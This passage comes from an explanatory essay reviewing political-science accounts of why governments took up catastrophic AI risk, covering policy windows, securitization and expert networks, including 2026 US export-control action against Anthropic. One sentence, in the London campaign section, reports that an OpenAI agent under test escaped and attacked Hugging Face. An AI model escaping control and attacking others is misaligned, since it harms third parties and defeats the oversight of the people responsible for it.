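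For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but so are those in many other industries, and tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. Politicians also acted on current problems. Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, among other things. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk.

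They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but allow that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer, but readers can check the laws and orders themselves.

Their evidence is good on laws and public debate, which can cover several subjects at once, but weaker on how ministers and officials divide their limited time. British ministers, for example, had neglected their work on public bodies' use of algorithms by the time of the Bletchley summit. Nobody has shown that the summit caused this, but counting new laws would not reveal neglect of this kind.

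Some supporters of the distraction argument also stand to benefit from it. Nick Clegg made it while he was president of global affairs at Meta, which had commercial reasons to oppose rules on future models. People who judge arguments by who benefits would have to be as suspicious of this one as of the extinction warnings.

### The Trump administration's turn in June 2026

The Trump administration's 2026 policy counts against the claim that donors and safety-minded companies manufactured the fear, because the administration distrusted them and still acted. In June 2026 the president issued an order seeking access to the most capable models up to thirty days before their release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, describes the policy as a licensing system in practice. The order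 called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1.

Open Philanthropy's grants are unlikely to explain a policy of the government Sacks had advised. Sebastian Mallaby's explanation is more believable. He attributes the policy to Anthropic's Mythos having become good enough at hacking to threaten banks. If he is right, officials can come to fear a model because of what it can do, even when they dislike the people who have been warning them.

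This doesn't prove that governments had good reason to be afraid in 2023, when models were far less capable. A model's skill at hacking also doesn't show that people are losing control of AI. Hacking is closer to the misuse that Andreessen had always conceded, although he wanted to counter it by using AI for defense, not by restricting models. Officials may also have had other motives, since they restricted a company that Sacks had attacked the previous autumn.

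The events weaken Sacks's charge of capture the most. He claimed that Anthropic had frightened officials to protect its business, but officials responded by taking its best products off the market for almost three weeks. Yandle's milder warning could still come true, because large companies can wait out a government review more easily than start-ups can. The events may also give AlgorithmWatch some support, since Washington used a national security tool when it finally forced a leading company to withdraw its models, and did not act over discrimination or privacy.

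The quarrel continued in August 2026. After an investor's comments on a podcast that Sacks cohosts, Amodei published a long defense of Anthropic's approach to regulation and how it talks about AI's risks. Sacks, no longer in his White House job, accused him of wanting a DMV for AI, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The DMV issues driver's licenses in many American states. Microsoft's president had used the same comparison to argue for licensing.

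## Policy-window studies of the response to ChatGPT

Political scientists have a standard theory of how governments can ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months, and it applies whether or not anyone manufactured the alarm. John Kingdon set it out in a 1984 book about the US federal government, arguing that policy changes only when officials are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the people in power have a reason to adopt it, all at the same time. Scholars call this the multiple streams framework, and several have applied it to AI.

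### How a window opens and closes

Kingdon built on a 1972 model that compared organizations to garbage cans, into which people throw problems, solutions and decisions in no particular order. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes the model's description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) contrast this with the orderly process in which a politician identifies a problem, civil servants work out the options and the politician picks the best one. Kingdon thought these activities went on separately, like three streams, and could happen in any order.

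In the problem stream, bad conditions compete for officials' attention. Officials may notice a condition when an indicator changes suddenly, an earlier policy visibly fails, or a focusing event such as a plane crash occurs. For example, they notice 10 percent unemployment if it has jumped from 6 percent, but not if it has always been that high. Even a dramatic event may not hold their attention unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

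In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups develop solutions, often years before any politician wants one. They circulate papers, discuss ideas informally and revise them until they seem workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. An idea that officials can carry out under existing law has an advantage over one that needs a new law. Many solutions were first developed for a different problem.

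The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and the "national mood". Kingdon used "national mood" to mean politicians' sense of the climate of opinion more than poll results.

A policy entrepreneur tries to join the streams by persuading officials that a favorite solution answers a problem the officials have just noticed. Kingdon compared such people to surfers waiting for a big wave. Some windows open predictably, as with elections and annual budgets, while others follow disasters. Most close before anyone can use them, because attention moves to something else.

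### What filled the streams in 2022 and 2023

This theory would predict the long neglect of catastrophic AI risk. Cairney and Zahariadis note that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. Before ChatGPT, the people who worried about catastrophic AI risk could describe the problem but had few proposals that a government could adopt. In 2016, the White House's science council said that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

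ChatGPT then drew attention to AI, and the Bing chatbot's strange conversation, GPT-4 and the two public statements of spring 2023 sustained that attention. An earlier policy failure on social media also contributed. Senator Blumenthal's regret over it fits Kingdon's idea that officials learn from policies that went wrong.

By then people were proposing a pause in training, licenses, tests before release and reports to the government. Two of the measures that governments adopted look like existing solutions applied to a new problem. President Biden's executive order based its reporting threshold on compute, which Ben Buchanan had first valued as leverage over China, and Britain's taskforce was originally meant to promote growth.

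The politics stream differed between the United States and Britain. Biden could act without Congress under the Defense Production Act. Sunak's party controlled Parliament, so he could probably have passed a law, but he didn't want one. In both countries, the alarm of that spring made it awkward for leaders to do nothing. Zahariadis, who has studied fear as a form of national mood, finds that it mainly blocks policy options and seldom helps one pass. That fits 2023 fairly well, since frightened politicians knew they had to respond but did not know how.

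The theory also explains reasonably well which proposals succeeded. The six-month pause had little support among the specialists who advise governments, and no government adopted it. Licensing had supporters in Congress, but it needed a new law and the companies disagreed about it. The reporting requirement used an existing statute and cost companies little. An account based on company lobbying would also predict mild rules, though it has more trouble explaining one that some companies disliked.

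The window narrowed as opponents organized and a new US administration took office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government came to worry about overregulation and opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Leicht thinks the window was always too small for the policies advocates pursued.

None of this explains why some governments concentrated on catastrophic risk. Cairney and Zahariadis describe how the attacks of September 11, 2001 put airport security, national defense and civil liberties on the agenda together, and people then fought over which would get a response. ChatGPT likewise raised questions about cheating, copyright, jobs and extinction. Kingdon's theory can explain why there was an opening, but explaining who used it still requires evidence about particular advisers, companies and campaigners.

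### What Washington wrote about AI from 2016 to 2020

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, used Kingdon's framework to study the years before ChatGPT. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), he analyzed 63 documents, totaling about 2,300 pages, that the federal government had posted on AI.gov as key to its AI strategy. He labeled more than 4,100 paragraphs with the problems, solutions, events and experts they mentioned. He also calculated each label's share of a document so that a few very long reports would not dominate the results.

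Schiff looked for three ways of framing AI: as a source of innovation and growth, as an ethical question, and as a contest between countries. Innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four, although ethics came up in almost as many documents as innovation (57 and 59). Ethics often appeared in an introduction and got little attention after that, or became a means to something else, as when officials wanted the public to trust AI so that people would adopt it. The most common problem in the documents was how to realize AI's benefits.

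He expected to find more about harm. The press had covered biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars, but these barely appeared in the documents. Nearly 96 percent of the focusing events he counted belonged to traditional categories such as technical advances, military developments and industry's adoption of AI. Warnings from well-known people like Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were "hardly present".

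Schiff's count of the problems mentioned in government documents is the best numerical evidence that the executive branch neglected catastrophic risk, although he was not trying to measure that. His final list of 16 problems includes safety, misuse and value alignment, but not catastrophe. He left out problems that averaged no more than one mention per document, so its absence may mean that officials seldom wrote about it. He labeled the paragraphs alone, and the government had chosen the documents, which would not have included a private memo about losing control of AI.

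Schiff uses Kingdon's theory to give two reasons why so little of the talk about ethics became policy. Some demands, such as reducing inequality, were more than American policymakers would accept. Others lacked a practical method. In 2019 the government's standards agency reported broad agreement that ethics should affect AI standards, but said it wasn't clear how. Officials couldn't write a standard for fairness, and they were even less likely to have one for superintelligence.

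A second study by Schiff, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), tested whether politicians followed the public. It compared 4.9 million public tweets that used the hashtag #AI between 2017 and 2019 with tweets about AI from members of Congress. The members posted only 1,477, or fewer than three per seat in three years. In weeks when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), they posted about one and a half more tweets than usual, an increase of 22 percent.

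The connection was nearly as strong for tweets about innovation. For tweets about ethics, the estimated increase was 13 percent, which could easily have been due to chance, and for tweets about competition between countries it was close to zero. People who use the hashtag are not typical voters, and Schiff warns that both groups may have been reacting to the same news.

His results make 2023 a little harder to explain. If Congress used to follow the public mainly on AI's economic promise, greater public interest alone should have led to more speeches about growth. But the share of congressional AI tweets that mentioned ethics also rose, from almost none to about half, without the public clearly leading. Members of Congress were therefore becoming more concerned about AI's harms before ChatGPT came out, and probably got much of that concern from somewhere other than Twitter.

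One possible source is the policy entrepreneurs themselves. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes a field experiment, run with an AI think tank, that sent emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story and others expert information. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that the stories were as persuasive as the expert information. That may help explain why people repeatedly played fake voices to politicians in 2023. But a reply to an email doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a law.

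According to *How new issues become polarized*, state legislators considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022, before the policy window supposedly opened. Much of the early legislation concerned the public sector's own use of AI, so it is evidence against the claim that governments neglected AI in general, but not against the claim that they neglected catastrophic risks.

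### Why GPT-3 opened no window

OpenAI's GPT-3 astonished specialists in 2020, but it didn't lead presidents and prime ministers to call in the heads of AI companies. If a surprising advance in AI were enough to open a policy window, GPT-3 should have opened one.

Kingdon's theory offers several reasons why GPT-3's release in 2020 didn't open a policy window. Most people who used GPT-3 that year were developers and researchers with access from OpenAI, while anyone could try ChatGPT for free. Governments were occupied with the pandemic. There were also fewer proposals for regulating large models, and the Trump administration had set out to promote American AI. All of these are plausible, but too much changed between 2020 and 2023 for the comparison to show which of them mattered.

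Events within 2022 suggest that visibility mattered more than capability. OpenAI had finished training the models behind ChatGPT early that year, Biden was already president, and many of the same policy ideas were available. Yet there was little public reaction until OpenAI released the chatbot at the end of November. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though, because a Google engineer's claim in June 2022 that a language model was sentient made headlines, and no government reorganized its AI policy. The public couldn't try Google's model. Perhaps people had to use such a system themselves before politicians would take notice, but that is a lot to infer from so few cases.

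GPT-3 had some effect on policy. It was the main example in Buchanan's 2020 article on restricting chips, and the government restricted them before ChatGPT came out. So GPT-3 may have influenced a few future officials but not the public.

Kingdon's followers can partly answer this. Cairney and Zahariadis say that an American president can often raise an issue but not produce the solution or win Congress's approval, except perhaps in foreign policy. The chip controls were foreign policy, and executive branch officials identified the problem, designed the rule and issued it, so they had less need of a policy window.

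### Companies in every stream

Large technology companies may also be able to influence the whole policy process. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat ChatGPT's release as a focusing event, mainly one that accelerated the concentration of power in a few companies rather than one that frightened governments. They build theory by examining how the companies influence each of Kingdon's streams, so they list possible routes to influence more than they test whether a company changed a particular decision.

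Khanal and colleagues also include a fourth stream, for technology. Earlier versions of this idea centered on innovation, but theirs centers on Big Tech, which they think acts mainly in its own interest.

In a poster about the study, Khanal and colleagues write that the companies affect the problem stream by hiring leading researchers, paying for academic work and buying much of the advertising that journalism depends on. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* gives the example of Google firing Timnit Gebru, who had spoken publicly about the risks of new kinds of AI. In the policy stream, the companies own the digital infrastructure that governments use, which makes solutions based on their products look cheap and practical. In the politics stream, they lobby, finance politicians and hire former officials.

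Khanal and colleagues conclude that the streams of problems, solutions and politics are no longer independent. Kingdon's theory assumes that they are, which is one of the six assumptions it took from the garbage can model, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. If the streams develop separately, even a powerful lobbyist has to wait for them to align by chance, but a company that influences all three can help align them. OpenAI, for example, released the product that got politicians' attention, and less than six months later its chief executive offered the Senate a solution.

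OpenAI probably didn't plan this, since it had released ChatGPT as a research preview. The overlap also occurs outside companies. Cairney and Zahariadis cite research on Texas school policy in which the same people raised problems and solved them. The Future of Life Institute did the same in its pause letter. In the Gulf monarchies, the government can bring the streams together. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) attributes AI policy there to directives from the top, such as Vision 2030, rather than to competing groups as in a Western democracy.

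Taking part in every stream doesn't guarantee success. Altman never got the licensing law he wanted. Meta and IBM lobbied against rules that other companies had welcomed, so "Big Tech" had no single position to impose.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, acknowledge some of these limits. They argue that the companies can change how policy windows emerge and who exploits them, but that institutions and politics still constrain the results. In *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, an article from his university, NUS, Taeihagh said that he and his colleagues had expected more clashes between companies and governments but instead saw "symbiosis", because governments wanted AI for their own work. A minister who depends on a company's products may therefore treat it gently even without being lobbied.

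### What would count against the theory

Kingdon's framework can explain what happened in 2023, but it could have explained almost any other outcome too. If Congress had passed a licensing law, we could say that Altman had joined the streams. Since it didn't, we can say that the politics stream wasn't ready. Cairney and Zahariadis mention the complaint that these explanations bring in policy windows after the fact, like a deus ex machina. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) argues that the flexible metaphor is the theory's weakness and that most scholars describe it superficially. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard summaries of his theory, but only 334 had abstracts that mentioned applying it.

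Its defenders have tried to make it stricter. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* describes theoretical and methodological advances over the past decade, and Cairney and Zahariadis propose five hypotheses that a case could contradict. Schiff notes that a stricter definition of focusing events limits them to sudden, uncommon and usually harmful events in a particular place. ChatGPT was available in much of the world and hadn't obviously hurt anyone, so it wasn't a focusing event by that definition.

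Major action on catastrophic AI risk before November 2022 would count against the claim that ChatGPT opened the window. The known cases fall a little short of that. The chip controls were major, but their stated purpose was different. Britain promised in 2021 to assess long-term AI risks, but the promise had little force. If records showed that fear of losing control of AI was a main reason for the chip controls, they would seriously weaken the claim.

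The other obvious test is to look at shocks that led to no government action. GPT-3 and the Google engineer's claim show that startling news about AI doesn't always open a policy window. They don't refute Kingdon, who thought an event would accomplish little without a solution and a receptive government. To test his theory, someone would have to judge, before looking at what happened, how ready the solutions and politicians were.

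Comparing countries comes closest to testing policy-window theory, because ChatGPT reached many of them at about the same time. The theory predicts that governments with a bill already in progress would be the most likely to pass one. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and CSIS describes it as scrambling to modify the act to cover generative models. Britain and the United States had no comparable bill and passed none. This supports the theory, since the EU's draft existed before ChatGPT was released. But the EU may be more inclined to regulate, which would explain both the draft and the law.

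Forecasts protect better against hindsight. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who wanted to get something done on AI to prepare for a window right after the November 2026 midterms and to use it before the primaries closed it. The Trump administration acted before the midterms, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but that was executive action, and Leicht may have had legislation in mind.

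OpenAI's chief lobbyist gave a different date for the window. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on September 9 that recent advances had created a brief opportunity. He urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, and proposed applying them only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. He had a problem, a solution and a deadline, as Kingdon would expect of a policy entrepreneur, and an obvious interest in persuading Congress that the window was open. A new law would support both men's forecasts, but if Congress doesn't pass one, Leicht's will be more useful because he also said when the window would close.

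## Studies of how AI came to be spoken of as a security threat

Kingdon's framework can explain why 2023 was a good year to propose AI policy, but not why some leaders talked about survival that year. In a 1998 book, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and other people accept this, a process they called securitization.

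### How an issue becomes a matter of security

E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, uses France in November 2015 as an example. After terrorists attacked Paris, President François Hollande said that France was at war with an army of jihadists, and he announced border controls and a state of emergency. Hollande was the speaker, France was the "referent object" (the thing to be protected), and the Islamic State group was the existential threat. The state of emergency was an exceptional measure, one that normal politics would not have allowed. If his audience had not agreed, the securitization would have failed, and Hollande would have made only a "securitizing move".

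This draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people can do things by saying them, as when someone makes a promise or names a ship. A leader who calls something a security threat claims the right to deal with it outside the usual rules.

A threat studied this way can still be real. The Islamic State, for example, did organize attacks in Europe. Scholars who use the theory ask how people came to accept a threat, not whether they were right to, so their work can't settle the argument between safety advocates and the critics who think advocates manufactured the alarm.

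In *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, Stritzel (2007) explains that, for Buzan and his colleagues, an audience is more likely to accept something as a security threat when the speaker follows the usual form of a security claim and has authority with that audience, and when the danger has features that make it easy to present as a threat. Stritzel objects that they left the audience vague, since it is often unclear which audience matters most or when it has been persuaded. This difficulty arises in 2023, because Rishi Sunak was the audience for the heads of three AI companies in May but by November was himself addressing 27 other governments.

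### Humanity against the nation

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver extended the theory to threats larger than those between states. In a macrosecuritization, the thing to be protected can be a civilization or all of humanity. They noted that states easily cast one another as threats, but anyone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

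The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why governments so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. His dissertation examined the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI from 2014 onward, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Because no world authority can act for humanity, he argued, the outcome depends on the great powers. They hear two competing stories, one in which humanity is in danger and countries should take extraordinary action together, and another in which a rival endangers the nation. When the second story prevails, they fear the rival more than the shared danger.

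Sears thought three things influence which story prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups over the state, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. In a separate paper, he counted only the United States, China and Russia as great powers, because only they had the means to destroy humanity. By that standard, the Bletchley summit mattered mainly for its effect on the United States and China, which both signed the declaration without agreeing there to limit their AI developers.

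Sears died in March 2023, a few days before the date on the pause letter, so he couldn't have adjusted his theory to fit what followed. Later events are therefore a fairer test of his theory than of most other explanations of why governments turned to AI risk that year.

The history behind Sears's thesis is disputed. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a LessWrong post that applies his work, lists the ozone hole, nuclear winter and biological weapons as at least partial successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has failed so far, and look for the reason in ideas about time. Because there are few cases and little agreement about which succeeded, the thesis is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a law.

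### No accepted move, then a partly accepted one

In the terms of securitization theory, governments neglected catastrophic AI risk because they had not accepted any securitizing move, meaning an attempt to present it as a security threat. The White House's science council rejected one such attempt in 2016, and Schiff found that federal AI documents barely mentioned famous people's warnings.

The chip controls of October 2022 show that US officials already treated AI as a security issue before ChatGPT, but they saw China as the threat.

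In 2023 the speakers had more authority, and included Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of leading AI companies and eventually a prime minister. According to E-IR, a speaker trying to securitize an issue describes a threat, warns of a point of no return and offers a way out. The pause letter offered a way out, which no government took, while the Center for AI Safety's statement proposed no measures. This difference probably affected how governments responded, because politicians could agree with the statement without doing anything exceptional. The Bletchley Declaration was much closer to the statement than to the letter.

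Even so, the audience at Bletchley accepted the move only in part. Ciaran Martin wrote in an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government that the most important difficulty there was a lack of consensus about what the challenges were. The UK government, which hosted the summit, was cautious too, and attached a note to its discussion paper on frontier AI saying that it did not represent a policy position. Some outsiders thought governments had accepted far too much. Castro, in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, objected to so many governments lending legitimacy to the idea of existential AI risk.

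The governments that signed may also have meant different things by "safety". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analyzed official AI texts from 2023 to 2025 by linking terms that appeared within 15 words of each other. The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European Union's texts, "robustness" in American ones and "stability" in Chinese ones. The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Governments could therefore sign the same declaration on AI safety while one was thinking of reliable software and another of social order.

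The theory describes the change much better than it explains it. Saying that governments ignored a danger because they hadn't accepted it as one is nearly circular. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) does argue that some moves succeed because abstract threats meet little resistance, since nobody has direct experience that contradicts them. The history of AI suggests the opposite. The threat was at its most abstract before 2022, when hardly any politician took it up, and it became more widely accepted after millions of people had used a chatbot.

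### Twenty-five texts and thirty codes

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, made the most detailed attempt to apply the theory to the United States. They chose 25 "speech acts", including government reports, executive orders, scientists' statements, and articles from CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

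They mainly distinguish threats from risks. Someone who describes a threat points to a direct danger, usually from an identifiable enemy, and calls for exceptional measures, while someone who describes a risk points to conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions. For example, a rival army with AI weapons would be a threat, and the spread of models that might help somebody make a pathogen would be a risk. In normal politics, people weigh an issue against other things they want, and nobody claims that survival is at stake.

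The most detailed comparison Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make is between President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. In the order, "risk" made up 42.24 percent of all the codes they assigned, "regulation" 20.32 percent and "militarization" 1.60 percent. In the commission's report, "regulation" made up 3.34 percent and "militarization" 10.67 percent. They conclude that the White House spoke mostly of risks and the commission mostly of threats.

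Scientists mostly described AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. In statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, researchers warned of catastrophic risks and called for international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify these statements as macrosecuritization based on risk. They classify the Center for AI Safety's statement as macrosecuritization based on threat, because it referred to extinction and listed AI alongside nuclear war.

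The counts of codes that appeared together are more informative than the two-document comparison. "Regulation" appeared with "catastrophic" 19 times but with "adversary" only once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". In these texts, at least, the discussion of rules to prevent catastrophe was separate from the discussion of military strength against rivals.

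A corpus this small can show that both ways of talking existed and suggest who used each. We can't use it to judge how common either was, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected government reports that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so a report about AI and economic growth would not have qualified. Schiff's 63 documents are better evidence of what the government usually wrote about.

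The study also can't show that anything changed in 2023. The commission's report and the executive order came from different kinds of institution, in different years and under different presidents, and a commission on national security would probably write about adversaries at any time. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the president's politics might explain the difference, but say they have too few texts to tell.

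The 42 percent figure also doesn't measure fear of catastrophe, because an official who worried only about biased hiring software would write about risk and regulation too, and much of the order concerned such harms. The article reports no check on whether a second person would have coded the texts the same way. Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study. They recommend that governments treat AI as a risk to manage cooperatively, which is reasonable, but the word counts don't establish it.

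### Did 2023 produce any exceptional measures?

Most of what governments did that year, from the summit to the voluntary commitments, was ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that even the order's reporting requirement could fall within normal politics, since the pharmaceutical and aviation industries have similar duties. This is in tension with their description of the same order as a form of securitization, which they defend on the grounds that it singled AI out from other risks and named national security as something to protect.

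Whether this counts as securitization depends on whether the definition requires emergency action, which Buzan and his colleagues never quite settled. Floyd (2016) shows in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* that they made emergency action part of the definition in one passage, but in another required only that someone argue that an existential threat exists. She adds that democracies rarely suspend the law in an emergency. Their exceptional measures are usually new laws, new emergency powers, or existing security or emergency laws applied to new problems.

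Biden's use of the Defense Production Act for AI arguably fits the last description. But by Buchanan's account, companies could comply with little effort, so the measure was exceptional only in its legal form.

Floyd would drop the requirement for exceptional measures. For her, securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat, the government changes its behavior, and that person cites the threat as the reason. Sunak's Britain meets this test, as does part of Biden's order, which dealt with biological dangers in unusual detail. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that the order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The case for securitization is weaker for loss of control, because people could support a rule about pathogens without believing in that risk.

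Governments took stronger measures when they had a foreign rival in mind. The United States cut China off from advanced chips, and *High vs. Low AGI* counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as another successful securitization. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, a stronger measure than any government had taken against catastrophic risk in 2023. Sears would probably have expected security powers to develop this way, although in this case officials used one of them against an American company.

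### Who would speak for humanity?

Some scholars doubt that governments should securitize "humanity" even if they could. Sears's *Existential security* (2020) proposed a new kind of security policy that would protect humankind through mutual restraint and resilience. Hobson and Corry (2023) replied under the same main title, and cited Sunak's recent meetings with AI companies as a sign that the idea of existential risk was entering mainstream politics. Tom Hobson works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so these doubts come partly from inside the field.

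Hobson and Corry argue that humanity has never been a single group with a single interest. People have often used the word to exclude those they called savages, and the dangers that supposedly face everyone are unequally shared. Somebody would have to decide what humanity needs, and Hobson and Corry fear it would be "a global security elite" acting through the existing international hierarchy.

They also think it matters whether people are protecting humanity from a threat or a risk. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk may be distant and uncertain, so emergency powers against risks could spread and become permanent. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they say could lead to surveillance of the whole planet to prevent dangerous inventions.

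The events of 2023 support the worry about an elite more than the worry about surveillance. A few company heads, scientists and ministers did much to decide which dangers to humanity the summit would discuss, but governments gained few new powers, and none that resembled global policing. This criticism applies better to ControlAI's proposed ban on training large models outside one international laboratory, which would require someone to run the laboratory and catch violators.

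### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and the founder of an AI investment firm, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. He argued that superintelligence was a matter of national security, that the United States had to win, and that development would move into a government effort he called "the Project". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat Aschenbrenner as an exception among technical writers because he wanted to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China.

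*Against Aschenbrenner* supports that reading with a word count. Aschenbrenner's essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that advanced AI poses to humanity.

The post mainly argues that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the dangerous world he claimed to describe. Once officials believe that national survival depends on building superintelligence first, it says, they will race even if no rival is close, and they will find it hard to slow down later. It cites the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the American security establishment thought it was in a race that it wasn't really in. It also objects that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in a few words.

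A commenter replied that Aschenbrenner sincerely considers China the greater danger and thinks researchers could solve alignment within months if the United States had a big enough lead. If he's right about alignment, a national lead could protect everyone, and the disagreement is about whether a government that won a race would use its lead to be careful. Counting words can't show whether it would, though the missile gap is a reason for doubt.

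Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a position between Sears and Aschenbrenner. They point out that when a government makes companies guard their model weights from Chinese spies, it also keeps the weights from terrorists. States dismantled biological weapons programs for reasons of national security before they negotiated a treaty. In their view, national and global security conflict mainly when officials care more about beating a rival than about a danger they share with it.

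The essay came out seven months after the Bletchley summit, so it can't explain why governments turned to catastrophic risk. But it shows how easily the belief that AI would soon be immensely powerful could be used to argue for speeding up its development. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence faster.

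### A campaign in London

By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers supported a campaign asking the government to formally recognize superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). ControlAI organized the campaign, and Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, led it. The campaign is an unusually pure example of a securitizing move because it asked for the "security threat" label itself.

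They also had better conditions than the people who warned of extinction in 2023. The week before, OpenAI had revealed that an agent it was testing had escaped and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In The Spectator Australia, a member of the organization behind the lawmakers' statement compared its warning to Winston Churchill's early writing about atomic energy and argued that today's warnings come from the people building the systems.

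Berger told Ahmed that AI companies were racing toward something they admitted could threaten humanity's existence, and called for global regulation. But she said Britain was falling behind and relied completely on American and Chinese models. For her, success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI as well as recognition of the threat and "guardrails". Investment and regulation are compatible if Britain builds only modest systems. But Sears's work suggests that a government would find investment easier to accept, since Britain can pay for its own AI without anyone else's agreement but can't restrain superintelligence alone.

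## Studies of expert networks and policy framing

Before officials accept a warning about AI, they have to decide whether the people giving it know what they are talking about. Scholars use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and evidence and whose advice policymakers use. Other scholars study framing, which means presenting an issue as a particular kind of problem. If a chatbot tells someone how to make a poison, an official could see a faulty product, a security threat or a sign that a few companies have too much power. The official would consult different experts and consider different remedies depending on the framing.

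These ideas suggest another explanation for why governments turned to AI risk in 2023: officials began listening to different experts, who described AI as a different kind of problem. Officials' choice of experts could also explain the earlier neglect. In 2016 the White House's science council set aside fears of superintelligence partly because it agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

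### How a community of AI safety experts formed

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which Shazeda Ahmed wrote with colleagues from Princeton, grew out of her time as a graduate student at Berkeley. She kept meeting people there who were interested in effective altruism and superintelligence, a close-knit group on the edge of academic work on AI. In 2022, while Sam Bankman-Fried was still giving away his cryptocurrency fortune, she wondered what his money would do for them. Ahmed's team chose its subject before ChatGPT came out, whereas most explanations of the 2023 turn come from people who started with the outcome and looked for its causes. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had asked her colleagues why the work would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023.

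Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that they think hold the community together: online community-building, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Web forums and career advice bring people in. The careers organization 80,000 Hours favors problems that are important, solvable and neglected, and its job board has pointed readers toward OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government, Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive and what it might do. Researchers post papers on the forums, where other members build on them quickly without waiting for peer review. Prize competitions pay people to work on the community's questions.

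The team illustrates the path from community to policy with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, debates AI on the forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realizes that the community that shaped these choices is influencing companies, journalists and policymakers.

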